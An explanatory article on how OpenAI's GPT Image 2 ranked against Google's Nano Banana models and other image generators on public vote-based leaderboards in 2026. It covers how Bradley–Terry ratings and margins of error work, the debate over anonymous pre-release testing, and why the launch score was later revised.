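# How GPT Image 2 ranked against Nano Banana and other image generators after its April 2026 launch

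## The model, its rivals and how votes become a ranking

GPT Image 2 is an OpenAI model that creates images from a written request (a prompt) and edits existing ones. OpenAI released it on 21 April 2026 as the model for a new ChatGPT feature, ChatGPT Images 2.0. The series began with GPT Image 1 in March 2025 and continued with GPT Image 1.5 that December. OpenAI has since released versions 2.5 (September 2026) and 2.6 (November 2026).

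Much of what outsiders know about how GPT Image 2 compares with its rivals comes from votes on public websites. Voters see two images made from the same prompt by two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. A statistical model then turns many thousands of these votes into a ranking. On launch day, Arena, the best known of these sites, ranked GPT Image 2 first, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. Interpreting that lead requires knowing which version of GPT Image 2 people voted on and what a point means.

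### Modes and settings

People can use the model through ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send it requests, and results from one may not apply to the other.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two modes for the model in ChatGPT, instant and thinking. Only thinking mode has a separate reasoning stage, in which the system can search the web and plan the picture's contents. It can also produce several images from a single prompt. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) gives the maximum as eight, with the same characters and objects across the set. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, users have to select thinking mode, and the model's built-in knowledge ends in December 2025. A request for a chart of last month's inflation figures is therefore a fair test of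 thinking mode, but instant mode would almost certainly fail it.

The main choice in the API is the quality setting. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the company's guide for developers, lists low, medium and high for GPT Image 2, plus a default, "auto", that lets the software choose. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image costs $0.006 at low, $0.053 at medium and $0.211 at high. Developers also choose the image's dimensions, up to 3,840 pixels on the longer side. They can send a prompt straight to the image model or go through one of OpenAI's language models, which calls the image model as a tool and can handle several rounds of edits in a conversation.

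Quality and thinking are easy to confuse. The guide lists no thinking switch among GPT Image 2's settings. The API gained a similar setting with GPT Image 2.6, called "complexity", which controls how much the model plans before it renders and is separate from quality. So the word "high" after a model's name on a leaderboard refers to rendering quality. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, mixes up the two, describing GPT Image 1.5 as set to "high reasoning" in one paragraph and to "high quality" in another.

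The two most cited leaderboards tested GPT Image 2 at different quality settings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for 21 April 2026 lists "gpt-image-2 (medium)". The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists "GPT Image 2 (high)" at $211 per thousand images, which matches OpenAI's price for a high-quality square image. A journalist who types prompts into ChatGPT is testing a third setup, possibly with web search switched on. Testers can make sure that results from different months concern the same model by using the dated snapshot gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, which is listed on OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Image-2*.

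### Nano Banana and the other rivals

Google's image models have formal names as well as the nicknames most people use. The formal names follow those of Google's Gemini language models, in which "Pro" marks the larger models and "Flash" the faster, cheaper ones.

| Nickname | Google's formal name | Joined Arena's leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26 August 2025 |
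| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 21 November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 30 June 2026 |

Nano Banana 2.1 followed on 6 October 2026. Nano Banana 2 is newer than Nano Banana Pro but not bigger, so the numbering is slightly misleading. Google built Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, and it runs about four times as fast as Nano Banana Pro at roughly half the price per image. Writing for Google in *Pro-level image generation gets faster and more accessible with Nano Banana 2*, Gerstenhaber (2026) described it as combining the quality of the Pro model with the speed of a Flash model. When GPT Image 2 came out, Google therefore had two models that could be considered its best, and a careful comparison includes both.

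Five other families turn up near the top of the tables. The dates are those on which Arena listed them:

- MAI-Image comes from Microsoft. Version 2 appeared in March 2026, 2.5 in May and 2.6 in August.
- Grok Imagine comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which some tables now list as SpaceXAI. Its first image models appeared in February 2026 and version 2.0 in August.
- Muse Image, from Meta, appeared in July 2026, so nobody could compare it with GPT Image 2 at launch.
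- Seedream comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Version 4.5 dates from December 2025, 5.0 Lite from February 2026 and 5.0 Pro from July.
- Qwen-Image comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Version 2.0 Pro got a new edition two days after GPT Image 2's launch, and 3.0 Pro followed in August.

### The leaderboards before April 2026

Over the preceding winter, first place had gone back and forth. Nano Banana Pro topped the image leaderboards in November 2025. OpenAI answered in December with GPT Image 1.5, a launch it had brought forward after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over Google's progress. A copy of Arena's text-to-image table from February 2026, in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, has GPT Image 1.5 at 1,248, the better of two Nano Banana Pro entries at 1,237, and then a drop to Grok Imagine at 1,174. At the end of that month Nano Banana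 2 came in above them all. DeepLearning.AI's article gives the scores on four boards at that point:

| Board | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text to image | 1,248 | 1,238 | 1,280 |
| Arena, image editing | 1,407 | 1,398 | 1,401 |
| Artificial Analysis, text to image | 1,268 | 1,220 | 1,264 |
| Artificial Analysis, image editing | 1,268 | 1,250 | 1,233 |

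OpenAI's model led three of the boards and Google's newest model led one. The highest and lowest of the three models were at most 48 points apart on any board, and only nine points apart on Arena's editing board. Nano Banana 2's score on that editing board was based on only about 3,000 votes, compared with about 50,000 for GPT Image 1.5.

Its text-to-image score fell slightly afterwards. CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, an undated copy of the table from before GPT Image 2 joined, lists it at 1,266, ahead of GPT Image 1.5 at 1,244 and Nano Banana Pro at 1,235. The order had not changed, and in early April these tables suggested a close race between two companies, with the others some way behind.

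### From votes to ratings

Arena started in 2023 as a site for comparing chatbots, and its image leaderboards use the same method. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor enters a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before the site reveals the models' names. Hiding the names helps keep people's opinions of Google and OpenAI from affecting their votes, but it doesn't correct for personal taste or for votes cast after only a glance.

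The votes form a long list of results, such as "A beat B" and "C beat A". Counting each model's wins would be unfair because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 that works as follows.

1. Give every model a single positive number, its strength. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, the model predicts that A wins 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of their meetings.
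2. For a given set of strengths, work out how probable each recorded vote was, and multiply all those probabilities together.
3. Adjust the strengths until that product is as large as possible. The result is the set of strengths under which the votes that people really cast were most likely (statisticians call this maximum likelihood).
4. Convert strengths to a more readable scale by taking the base-10 logarithm, multiplying by 400 and adding a constant. The result is the rating on the leaderboard.

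Because of the logarithm, a ratio of strengths becomes a difference of ratings. If A's rating is d points above B's, the expected win rate for A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 400 in the formula comes from chess. Arpad Elo, whose name people still use for these scores, wanted a 200-point gap to mean a win probability of about 75%, because the US Chess Federation already used 200 points as the width of a playing class. University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, shows that doubling 200 to get 400 gives a win probability of 76% for a 200-point gap, close to Elo's target.

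To see what GPT Image 2's launch lead means, put d = 242. Then d/400 is 0.605, 10 to the power −0.605 is about 0.248, and 1/1.248 is 0.80. Two smaller gaps go the same way:

| Rating difference (d) | 10^(−d/400) | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 242 | 0.248 | 80% |
| 45 | 0.772 | 56% |
| 14 | 0.923 | 52% |

With a lead of 45 points, about what separated the top three models in February, voters would still choose the lower-rated model's picture 44 times in 100. At 14 points the two models are nearly even, and a person who tried ten prompts at home could not reliably tell which was ahead. Even at 242 points, the lower-rated model gets one vote in five. The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred picture was. A model that wins four votes out of five leads by 242 points whether voters find its pictures slightly nicer or vastly better.

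Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS, the research group from which Arena grew, explained its switch to the current method in a December 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*. It reasoned that an AI model mostly stays the same after release and that the site has the full history of votes, so it can calculate ratings from all of them at once and ignore their order. The group counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. It also warned that companies can change a model on their servers without telling anyone, which would violate the assumption that the model's strength is fixed.

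A bigger simplification is that each model gets only one number, even though its strength depends on what people ask it to draw. The method can rate two models that have rarely met by using the opponents they share, but it assumes that a model is equally strong on every kind of prompt. In the January 2026 data that Arena published when it introduced seven prompt categories, GPT Image 1.5 generally held first place overall while Nano Banana Pro did better at 3D imaging, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall and 6th for portraits. The overall rating is an average over whatever visitors request, and about 43% of their prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. OpenAI had other work in mind for GPT Image 2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) describes a release aimed at professionals, and an overall Arena rating is weak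 evidence of how well a model draws diagrams.

### Margins of error and tied ranks

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the boards print a margin beside it, such as 1,248±5. This margin gives a 95% confidence interval, which means that if people repeated the vote many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the rating that unlimited votes would produce. LMSYS originally calculated the margins by repeatedly drawing random samples from its votes, refitting the ratings and measuring how much they changed. LMArena, as the site was then known, later replaced this method with a direct formula in its published ranking code.

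A model's margin of error narrows as it receives more votes. On one Arena table from autumn 2026, a model with 2,697 votes has a margin of ±13 points, and one with 63,818 votes has a margin of ±5.

Ranks also need careful reading, because the 2026 tables have many near-ties. Arena lists a raw rank, which follows the scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place the model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this one's. In another Arena table from autumn 2026, Google's best entry scored 1,325±9, so its interval runs from 1,316 to 1,334. Three OpenAI models sit entirely above that interval, so its best possible place is fourth. Entries from Microsoft (1,329±5) and SpaceXAI (1,317±7) also reach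 above 1,316, so its worst is sixth. All three companies' entries have a spread of 4 to 6, and Arena counts them as tied. Microsoft's has the highest score of the three, so a press release could still correctly give its raw rank as fourth.

A lead can also be statistically solid but too small to matter in practice. If both scores have margins of ±5, a 14-point lead is very probably real because the intervals don't overlap, but it means winning only 52 votes in 100.

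The printed margin covers only sampling error in the votes. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a University of Michigan test of several rating methods on chatbot votes, in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. A new image model always has fewer than its older rivals. Arena reweights the votes so that how often a model appears does not bias its score, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. That seems a reasonable fix for the bias, but it can't supply the missing votes, so scores from a model's first days are the least reliable.

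The other worry is selection, because Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and gives them the results in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, criticised undisclosed testing of this kind and selective reporting of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of ±10, and releases the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about eight points too high through luck alone. As a safeguard, Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in after release. An eight-point error could decide a ranking where the gap is 14 points, but it hardly matters next to a lead of 242, so this objection is much stronger against the close rankings of February 2026 than against GPT Image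 2's first place in April.

### Ratings from different boards and dates

The win-rate formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model on a board would not change any prediction. The overall level of the scores is a convention that each board sets for itself. Boards also differ in who votes, which prompts they use and which rivals they include.

The overall level of scores on a single board can also change over time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1,339 and Nano Banana 2 a score of 1,255. By the autumn, their scores were 1,171 and 1,124, and GPT Image 1.5 had fallen from 1,265 to 1,105. The scale had changed; three models from two companies had not all become drastically worse over one summer. Comparing Nano Banana 2's June score with GPT Image 2's autumn score would therefore put Google's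 model 84 points ahead, even though it was 84 points behind on the June board.

Arena's scale has shifted because of documented changes to which votes it counts. In February 2026 it removed about 15% of text-to-image prompts from its calculations, such as requests for videos or plain-text résumés, and recomputed the ratings. Ratings rose for strong models and fell for weak ones, because votes on muddled prompts are close to random and had been pulling all the ratings towards the middle. In October 2026 Arena also began to count votes from image comparisons in its "Agent Mode". Scores from January and November 2026 therefore come from different mixes of votes, even for the same model.

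Comparing scores across leaderboards is even more misleading. GPT Image 2 opened at 1,512 on Arena at medium quality and stood at 1,339 on Artificial Analysis in June at high quality. The 173-point gap in favour of the cheaper, medium-quality setting is meaningless.

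## Arena's public votes at launch

On launch day, Arena ranked GPT Image 2 and its rivals on the same leaderboards, so their scores can be compared directly. Arena (2026) announced on X that GPT Image 2 had taken first place on all three of its image leaderboards. One ranks models on generating images from text. The other two rank them on editing, which Arena has split since January 2026 into changing one supplied picture and combining several.

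| Board, 21 April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | Runner-up | Lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 1,512 | Nano Banana 2 with web search, 1,270 | 242 | 80% |
| Single-image editing | 1,513 | Nano Banana Pro, 1,388 | 125 | 67% |
| Multi-image editing | 1,464 | Nano Banana 2, 1,374 | 90 | 63% |

Subtracting the leads Arena reported from GPT Image 2's scores gives the runners-up's scores. Arena called the 242-point gap the largest it had seen. In another post that day, it said that models from companies other than OpenAI and Google had stayed below 1,200 for most of the year. GPT Image 2 therefore led that group by more than 312 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 86%. Arena listed Microsoft's MAI-Image-2, Grok Imagine and Reve V1.5 among the models GPT Image 2 had beaten.

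GPT Image 2's lead was smaller in editing than in text to image. Its scores in text to image and single-image editing differed by one point, but its lead in text to image was almost twice as large because Google's best model scored much lower there. In multi-image editing, the ratings imply that voters would choose Nano Banana 2's picture over GPT Image 2's 37 times in 100.

Second place in single-image editing was close to a tie on Arena's 12 May board. An older OpenAI model had 1,393 points, three Google entries had 1,386 or 1,387, and all four had a rank spread of 2 to 5. GPT Image 2 led the older OpenAI model by about as much as it led the Google entries.

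Arena's setup, if anything, favoured Google. Arena ran GPT Image 2 at medium quality, and the high setting might have scored even higher. The Google model that came second in text to image had web search switched on, while OpenAI's entry was not labelled as having it.

### Gains by type of prompt

Arena also sorts text-to-image prompts into seven categories and ranks the models within each. Arena describes them as follows:

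- **Product, branding and commercial design:** logos, advertisements, packaging, and layouts for apps and websites.
- **3D imaging and modelling:** figurines, scale models and game-style assets, about 10% of prompts.
- **Cartoon, anime and fantasy:** illustrated styles and imaginary worlds.
- **Photorealistic and cinematic imagery:** pictures that should look like photographs or film stills, the most common category.
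- **Art:** particular movements and materials, such as Impressionism or stained glass.
- **Portraits:** people or characters whose face, expression or pose is the point of the picture.
- **Text rendering:** pictures that need readable, accurate lettering.

A prompt can belong to several categories. A request for a shampoo label, for example, involves both commercial design and lettering, so a model that improves at lettering will probably rank higher in both.

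In its launch-day thread, Arena compared GPT Image 2 with GPT Image 1.5 in each category. The gains ranged from 197 points in art to 316 in text rendering, which means GPT Image 2 would win about 76% of votes against its predecessor on art prompts and 86% on prompts that need lettering. The large gain in lettering fits OpenAI's aim of making the model useful for charts and diagrams. Lettering is also unusually easy to judge because garbled words are easy to spot.

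These figures are gains over OpenAI's own GPT Image 1.5, not leads over Google. Overall, the two are close. GPT Image 1.5 had 1,244 points in a copy of the table from shortly before the launch, so GPT Image 2 gained about 268 points on it and led Nano Banana 2 by 242. Within a single category, the difference could be much bigger. For example, if Nano Banana 2 had already been 100 points better than GPT Image 1.5 at lettering, OpenAI's 316-point gain would be a lead of 216 over Google. In 3D imaging, Nano Banana Pro was ahead of GPT Image 1.5 in January, so some of OpenAI's gain there probably just closed that gap.

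### Votes from before the release

Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, yet it listed GPT Image 2 on the day it was released. Most likely, people had already voted on it without knowing which model it was.

LMSYS (2024) set out the procedure for anonymous testing in March 2024. A test runs until the model's rating settles or the developer withdraws the model, and the developer receives a sample of the votes along with the rating. Arena's April 2026 policy keeps this procedure and requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared directly. If the developer releases one of its code-named models, Arena adds that model's score to the public board under its official name.

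In early April, three image models that fit this pattern appeared on Arena. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests next-gen Image V2 model on ChatGPT and LM Arena* (2026) listed them as packingtape-alpha, maskingtape-alpha and gaffertape-alpha. By 6 April they had disappeared from Arena, but some ChatGPT users still saw their images when asked to choose between two results. The day after the launch, TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026) linked all three names to GPT Image 2. It also listed two names from December 2025, Chestnut and Hazelnut, but those more likely belonged to GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI released that month.

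TestingCatalog didn't report which of the three versions OpenAI released. OpenAI could also have changed the model in the two weeks between its withdrawal from Arena and its launch, or tested another version that nobody noticed. The text of Arena's announcement gives no vote count or margin of error.

On 18 September 2025, Arena began labelling scores from anonymous testing "preliminary". The policy doesn't specify how many votes a model needs after its release to lose the label. A small margin of error doesn't remove it, because the label depends on when people voted. In OpenEnvision Lab's copy of the February 2026 text-to-image leaderboard, Grok Imagine's score was still preliminary after 11,585 votes, with a margin of error of only six points.

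Under this rule, a launch score from anonymous testing should have been preliminary. Neither the text of Arena's announcement nor its changelog entry for 21 April uses that word, so many people who repeated the 1,512 figure probably didn't know it was preliminary. Arena revised the score on 5 May. DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard for 25 May, lists GPT Image 2 at 1,388, still 117 points above Nano Banana 2.

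### Which votes count

Visitors to Arena can choose two named models and compare them side by side, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings. It also removes some of the anonymous votes. Arena's changelog records three filters that were in place before April 2026:

- **Anomalous voters.** Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically odd, on the grounds that they are choosing arbitrarily.
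- **Duplicate votes.** In January 2026, Arena began removing duplicates from its text-to-image votes.
- **Leaked identities.** The same January update applied an existing filter more consistently. It removes battles in which something gives away a model's name. A chatbot might mention its maker, and the equivalent in a picture would be a logo or watermark.

Arena reported that the January changes barely altered its rankings, which suggests that the earlier rankings didn't depend on bad votes. But the filters still can't catch a regular visitor who recognises the look of OpenAI's pictures and favours them for that reason.

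### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of Arena also concerns anonymous testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of 2 million chatbot battles, found that a few large companies used private tests far more than everyone else. In early 2025, Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main chatbot board, Google had ten, and academic labs had none.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how much a company gains by testing many variants and releasing the best. In one passage, testing ten variants raised the best simulated score by about 100 points. In another, testing 20 raised it by only about 50.

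The researchers also ran the experiment on Arena itself. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

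Another complaint was unequal access to data. Companies can collect the prompts that Arena sends to their models, and the researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. To test whether this data is useful, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena's prompts, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second version improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned to handle the kinds of prompts Arena's visitors write.

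The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began the study after concluding that Arena was showing one of their models too rarely.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of the criticism. LMArena said that its policy on anonymous testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could take part, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. It said the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores would vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

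The critics were partly right about disclosure. The 2024 policy described anonymous testing, but LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which implies that the policy hadn't made this clear.

LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is more believable. A model with about 3,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly ±10 to ±13 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 11 to 15 points above its true strength. A 100-point jump would require variants that differ in quality, and a company that picks the best of those is releasing a better model.

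The objection about data is harder to answer. New votes gradually correct a lucky score, but they can't correct the score of a model that has learned the tastes of Arena's visitors, because the new votes come from people with the same tastes.

The dispute led to a stricter rule. LMArena first proposed to mark a score as provisional only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. With three known variants, GPT Image 2 would not have received the label. The rule that took effect in September 2025 applies to any model tested anonymously before its release.

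The model a company tests on Arena may also differ from the one it releases. In April 2025, Arena found that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made that clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena's April 2026 policy still allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a visitor's request. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that line. It is unknown whether OpenAI used such a prompt for GPT Image 2.

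### How far the criticism applies to GPT Image 2

*The Leaderboard Illusion* studies chatbots and includes some data from Arena's vision board, where they answer questions about pictures, but it has no results for image generators. The same kind of anonymous testing happens on the image boards, as OpenAI's three code names show. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes the Google model's first editing score as preliminary too, so Google had probably also tested its model anonymously. *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5*, from The Rundown AI, reports the same label on GPT Image 2.5's scores in September.

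With three equally good variants, each with a margin of error of ±13 points, luck would add only about six points to the best score on average. There is little reason to think that an effect as large as the paper's 100 points applies here. Subtracting 100 points would still leave GPT Image 2 ahead by 142 points in text to image, or 69% of votes, but it would cut the model's lead in single-image editing to 25 points and eliminate its lead in multi-image editing.

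Arena's policy is to share conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. OpenAI may therefore have learned a good deal about what Arena's visitors like, but no public evidence shows whether it trained GPT Image 2 on their votes.

The paper recommended limiting private testing, for example to three variants per company at a time, and permanently publishing every score. OpenAI's three known variants would have fit within that limit. Publishing all three scores would have shown outsiders whether the released version clearly beat the other two or scored about the same.

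### What the voters were judging

Arena's voters choose to visit the site and write their own prompts, so they know what they were hoping to see. Because the prompts are varied and keep changing, developers can't prepare for a fixed list. For someone who wants attractive pictures for personal use, an expected win rate of 80% is good evidence.

Arena's public votes are weaker evidence that a model follows long instructions. One of Arena's example prompts asks for a misty Danish village with half-timbered houses, a bicycle carrying rye bread and wildflowers, a black cat with visible whiskers, a cracked windowpane, a frayed woollen scarf and a flock of starlings. Most voters would notice if the cat were missing, but far fewer would look for the scarf, so a picture without it could easily win on its lighting. Voters can also respond to things unrelated to quality. In May 2026, Arena reported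 that people in one type of chatbot battle tended to favour the answer on the left, and it adjusted its chatbot ratings to account for this.

Votes are even worse at measuring factual accuracy, because voters aren't given a correct answer to compare the images with. A visitor who asks for a diagram of the heart but doesn't know anatomy could choose a handsome picture with two valves swapped over a plainer, correct one. The 316-point gain in text rendering is good evidence that people preferred GPT Image 2's lettering to its predecessor's, but it is very little evidence of whether the numbers in its charts were right.

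Arena votes also don't test whether a model can meet the requirements of professional work. A designer may need an exact brand colour, or an edit that changes the background of a product photo without altering the small print on the packaging. Arena visitors can pick the image they prefer without having to use it in a finished product.

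## How the Arena lead changed from May to November 2026

On 5 May 2026, Arena revised GPT Image 2's two-week-old launch scores, explaining that the new score "reflects performance across Arena's full user base". The revision roughly halved the model's text-to-image lead over Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2 was still first in August, but Microsoft and xAI had narrowed the gap, and OpenAI's own GPT Image 2.5 overtook it in September. By late November, GPT Image 2 was fourth or fifth on Arena's tables, level with Microsoft's newest model and still ahead of every Google model.

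### Scores before and after the revision

Arena's notice of 5 May didn't give the old or new scores. The only possible record of the scores just before it is a copy of the leaderboard, *The AI Model Leaderboard*, on the site of Pixazo, a company that sells access to image models. It lists GPT Image 2 at 1,507 for text to image and 1,510 for editing, both within five points of the launch scores. The page is dated 13 April, which must be wrong because the model came out eight days later. If the copy does come from the two weeks after the launch, the rating had hardly changed before Arena revised it.

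The table below combines the launch scores, Arena's later tables and posts, and DataLearner's copy of the text-to-image board for 25 May. A dash means Arena's post included no score for Nano Banana 2.

| Board | Date | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Highest-rated other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 21 April | 1,512 | 1,270 | Nano Banana 2 |
| | 25 May | 1,388 | 1,271 | Nano Banana 2 |
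| | 3 June | 1,384 | 1,269 | Reve 2.0, 1,280 |
| | 10 August | 1,381 | – | MAI-Image-2.6, 1,336 |
| Single-image editing | 21 April | 1,513 | – | Nano Banana Pro, 1,388 |
| | 12 May | 1,467 | 1,386 | An older OpenAI model, 1,393 |
| | 22 May | 1,467 | 1,387 | An older OpenAI model, 1,392 |
| | Mid-August | 1,463 | – | Grok Imagine Image 2.0, 1,439 |
| Multi-image editing | 21 April | 1,464 | 1,374 | Nano Banana 2 |
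| | 16 November | 1,455 | 1,372 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1,527 |

On the two boards with scores from May, nearly all of GPT Image 2's fall had happened by the end of that month. In text to image, it had dropped 124 points by 25 May and lost only seven more by August. In single-image editing, it had dropped 46 points by 12 May, and its score was the same ten days and 12,000 votes later. The revised scores have changed little since, so they are the right ones for comparing GPT Image 2 with its rivals.

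The revision also removed most of GPT Image 2's extra advantage in text to image. On launch day, its lead over Google's best model was by far the largest in that category. On the later tables, it was still clearly ahead of Nano Banana 2 on all three boards, by 115 points in text to image, 80 in single-image editing and 83 in multi-image editing. Those leads correspond to expected win rates of 66%, 61% and 62%.

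### Why the score fell

A recalculation of every model's rating cannot be the main cause of GPT Image 2's drop, because other models' scores changed much less. Nano Banana 2's text-to-image score was 1,270 on launch day and 1,269 in June. In single-image editing, the top three Google entries lost one to four points between Arena's 26 March and 12 May boards, and two older OpenAI models lost five and eight. GPT Image 2 lost 46 points in three weeks.

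Stronger opponents don't explain the fall either. Between the launch and 12 May, Arena added only a handful of image models, from Alibaba, Luma AI and xAI. The best of them in single-image editing, apparently a new version of Grok Imagine, was 111 points behind GPT Image 2. Better rivals also shouldn't lower a model's rating, because the ratings already account for opponents' strength. Much stronger rivals had arrived by August, yet GPT Image 2's text-to-image score fell by only three points after 3 June.

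New models often lose a few points as votes come in. Nano Banana 2's text-to-image score fell from 1,280 in *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* to about 1,270 by April. Its single-image editing score on Arena fell from 1,401 in late February to 1,387 a month later, but older models on that board also fell by five to nine points, so only part of the drop was specific to Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2's text-to-image score fell about twelve times as much as Nano Banana 2's. Luck in picking the best of three test versions would explain only about six points of that fall.

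The launch-day category scores count against a more plausible explanation, that people began asking for different kinds of images. Early prompts full of posters and labels would have inflated GPT Image 2's overall score because it is good at lettering. But on launch day it scored at least 197 points higher than GPT Image 1.5 in all seven categories. On Arena's text-to-image table for 3 June, it was only 142 points ahead of the OpenAI entry that appears to be GPT Image 1.5. A different mix of prompts from those categories could not bring the average lead below 197. Unless a large share of prompts fall outside all seven, the launch scores must have been too high in at least some categories.

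Arena changed its mix of prompts a week after the revision. Since March it had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two random models. On 12 May it began counting the votes from these battles, whose prompts tend to be longer and harder, according to Arena. The change made no visible difference in single-image editing, where GPT Image 2 had the same score on 12 and 22 May. It could have contributed to the fall in text to image, where the first score after the revision dates from 25 May. It would be odd, though, for harder prompts to lower GPT Image 2's score by over 100 points without changing Nano Banana 2's.

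The remaining explanation is Arena's own, that a wider group of people voted. The phrase "full user base" implies that the launch score came from only part of it, but Arena didn't say which part. If the votes came from the anonymous tests in early April, the voters may have included enthusiasts who had read about the code names and went looking for OpenAI's new model. They might have written prompts designed to expose it, then voted for it once they recognised it. This is a guess, but such voting would inflate scores within every category, which a different mix of categories would not. Another possibility is that OpenAI released a slightly weaker version than the one people had tested.

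It is also unclear whether Arena discarded GPT Image 2's early votes. It has done this for at least one other model. In July, it rescored Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, on several boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. If Arena kept GPT Image 2's early votes, they would still be raising its revised score, so later voters must have liked the model even less than that score suggests.

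GPT Image 2 had 50,169 votes in single-image editing on 12 May and was gaining about 1,200 a day. At that rate, it would have collected only about 25,000 in the three weeks since its launch. Either votes came in much faster at first, which is plausible for a popular new model, or many of them were cast before the release.

### Uneven falls on the three boards

From launch to the latest score in the table, GPT Image 2 lost 131 points in text to image, 50 in single-image editing and nine in multi-image editing, so whatever inflated the launch scores didn't affect all three boards equally. If early voters had simply preferred OpenAI, that should have raised the editing scores about as much as the text-to-image score.

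One possible reason is that people who upload their own pictures can compare the result with the original. If someone asks to put a particular dog on a particular sofa, enthusiasts and casual visitors will mostly agree on which model got the dog right. Judging an image of "a misty village" depends more on taste, so it matters more who is voting. Arena hasn't published the data needed to test this.

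Ratings on different boards have no common scale, so the pattern doesn't show that GPT Image 2 is better at combining pictures than at creating them. The multi-image figure is also the least reliable of the three because it compares two dates almost seven months apart, and the score could have fallen in May and partly recovered. The November score also includes votes from Arena's Agent Mode, unlike the launch score.

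### Microsoft and xAI close in

GPT Image 2's text-to-image lead over second place shrank from 242 points on launch day to 45 on 10 August. About two-thirds of that loss, 131 points, came from a fall in its own score, and the other 66 points came from a higher-scoring runner-up. In single-image editing, its lead shrank from 125 points to 24, and the two causes contributed almost equally.

Microsoft made the steadiest progress. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) reported third place for the model in text to image on 26 May. The model fell to fourth on 3 June, with an Arena score of 1,254, when Reve 2.0, from the start-up Reve, entered at 1,280. Reve 2.0's margin of error was ±11, so it was tied with Nano Banana 2 for second place. Both were more than 100 points behind GPT Image 2.

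MAI-Image-2.5 did better in editing. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* gives its rank as of 2 June. The announcement also puts it ahead of "Nano Banana 2.1", which must be a mistake or a later change to the page, since Arena didn't list that model until October. Although MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second, Arena's posts from August imply that it scored 1,401, about 60 points below GPT Image 2.

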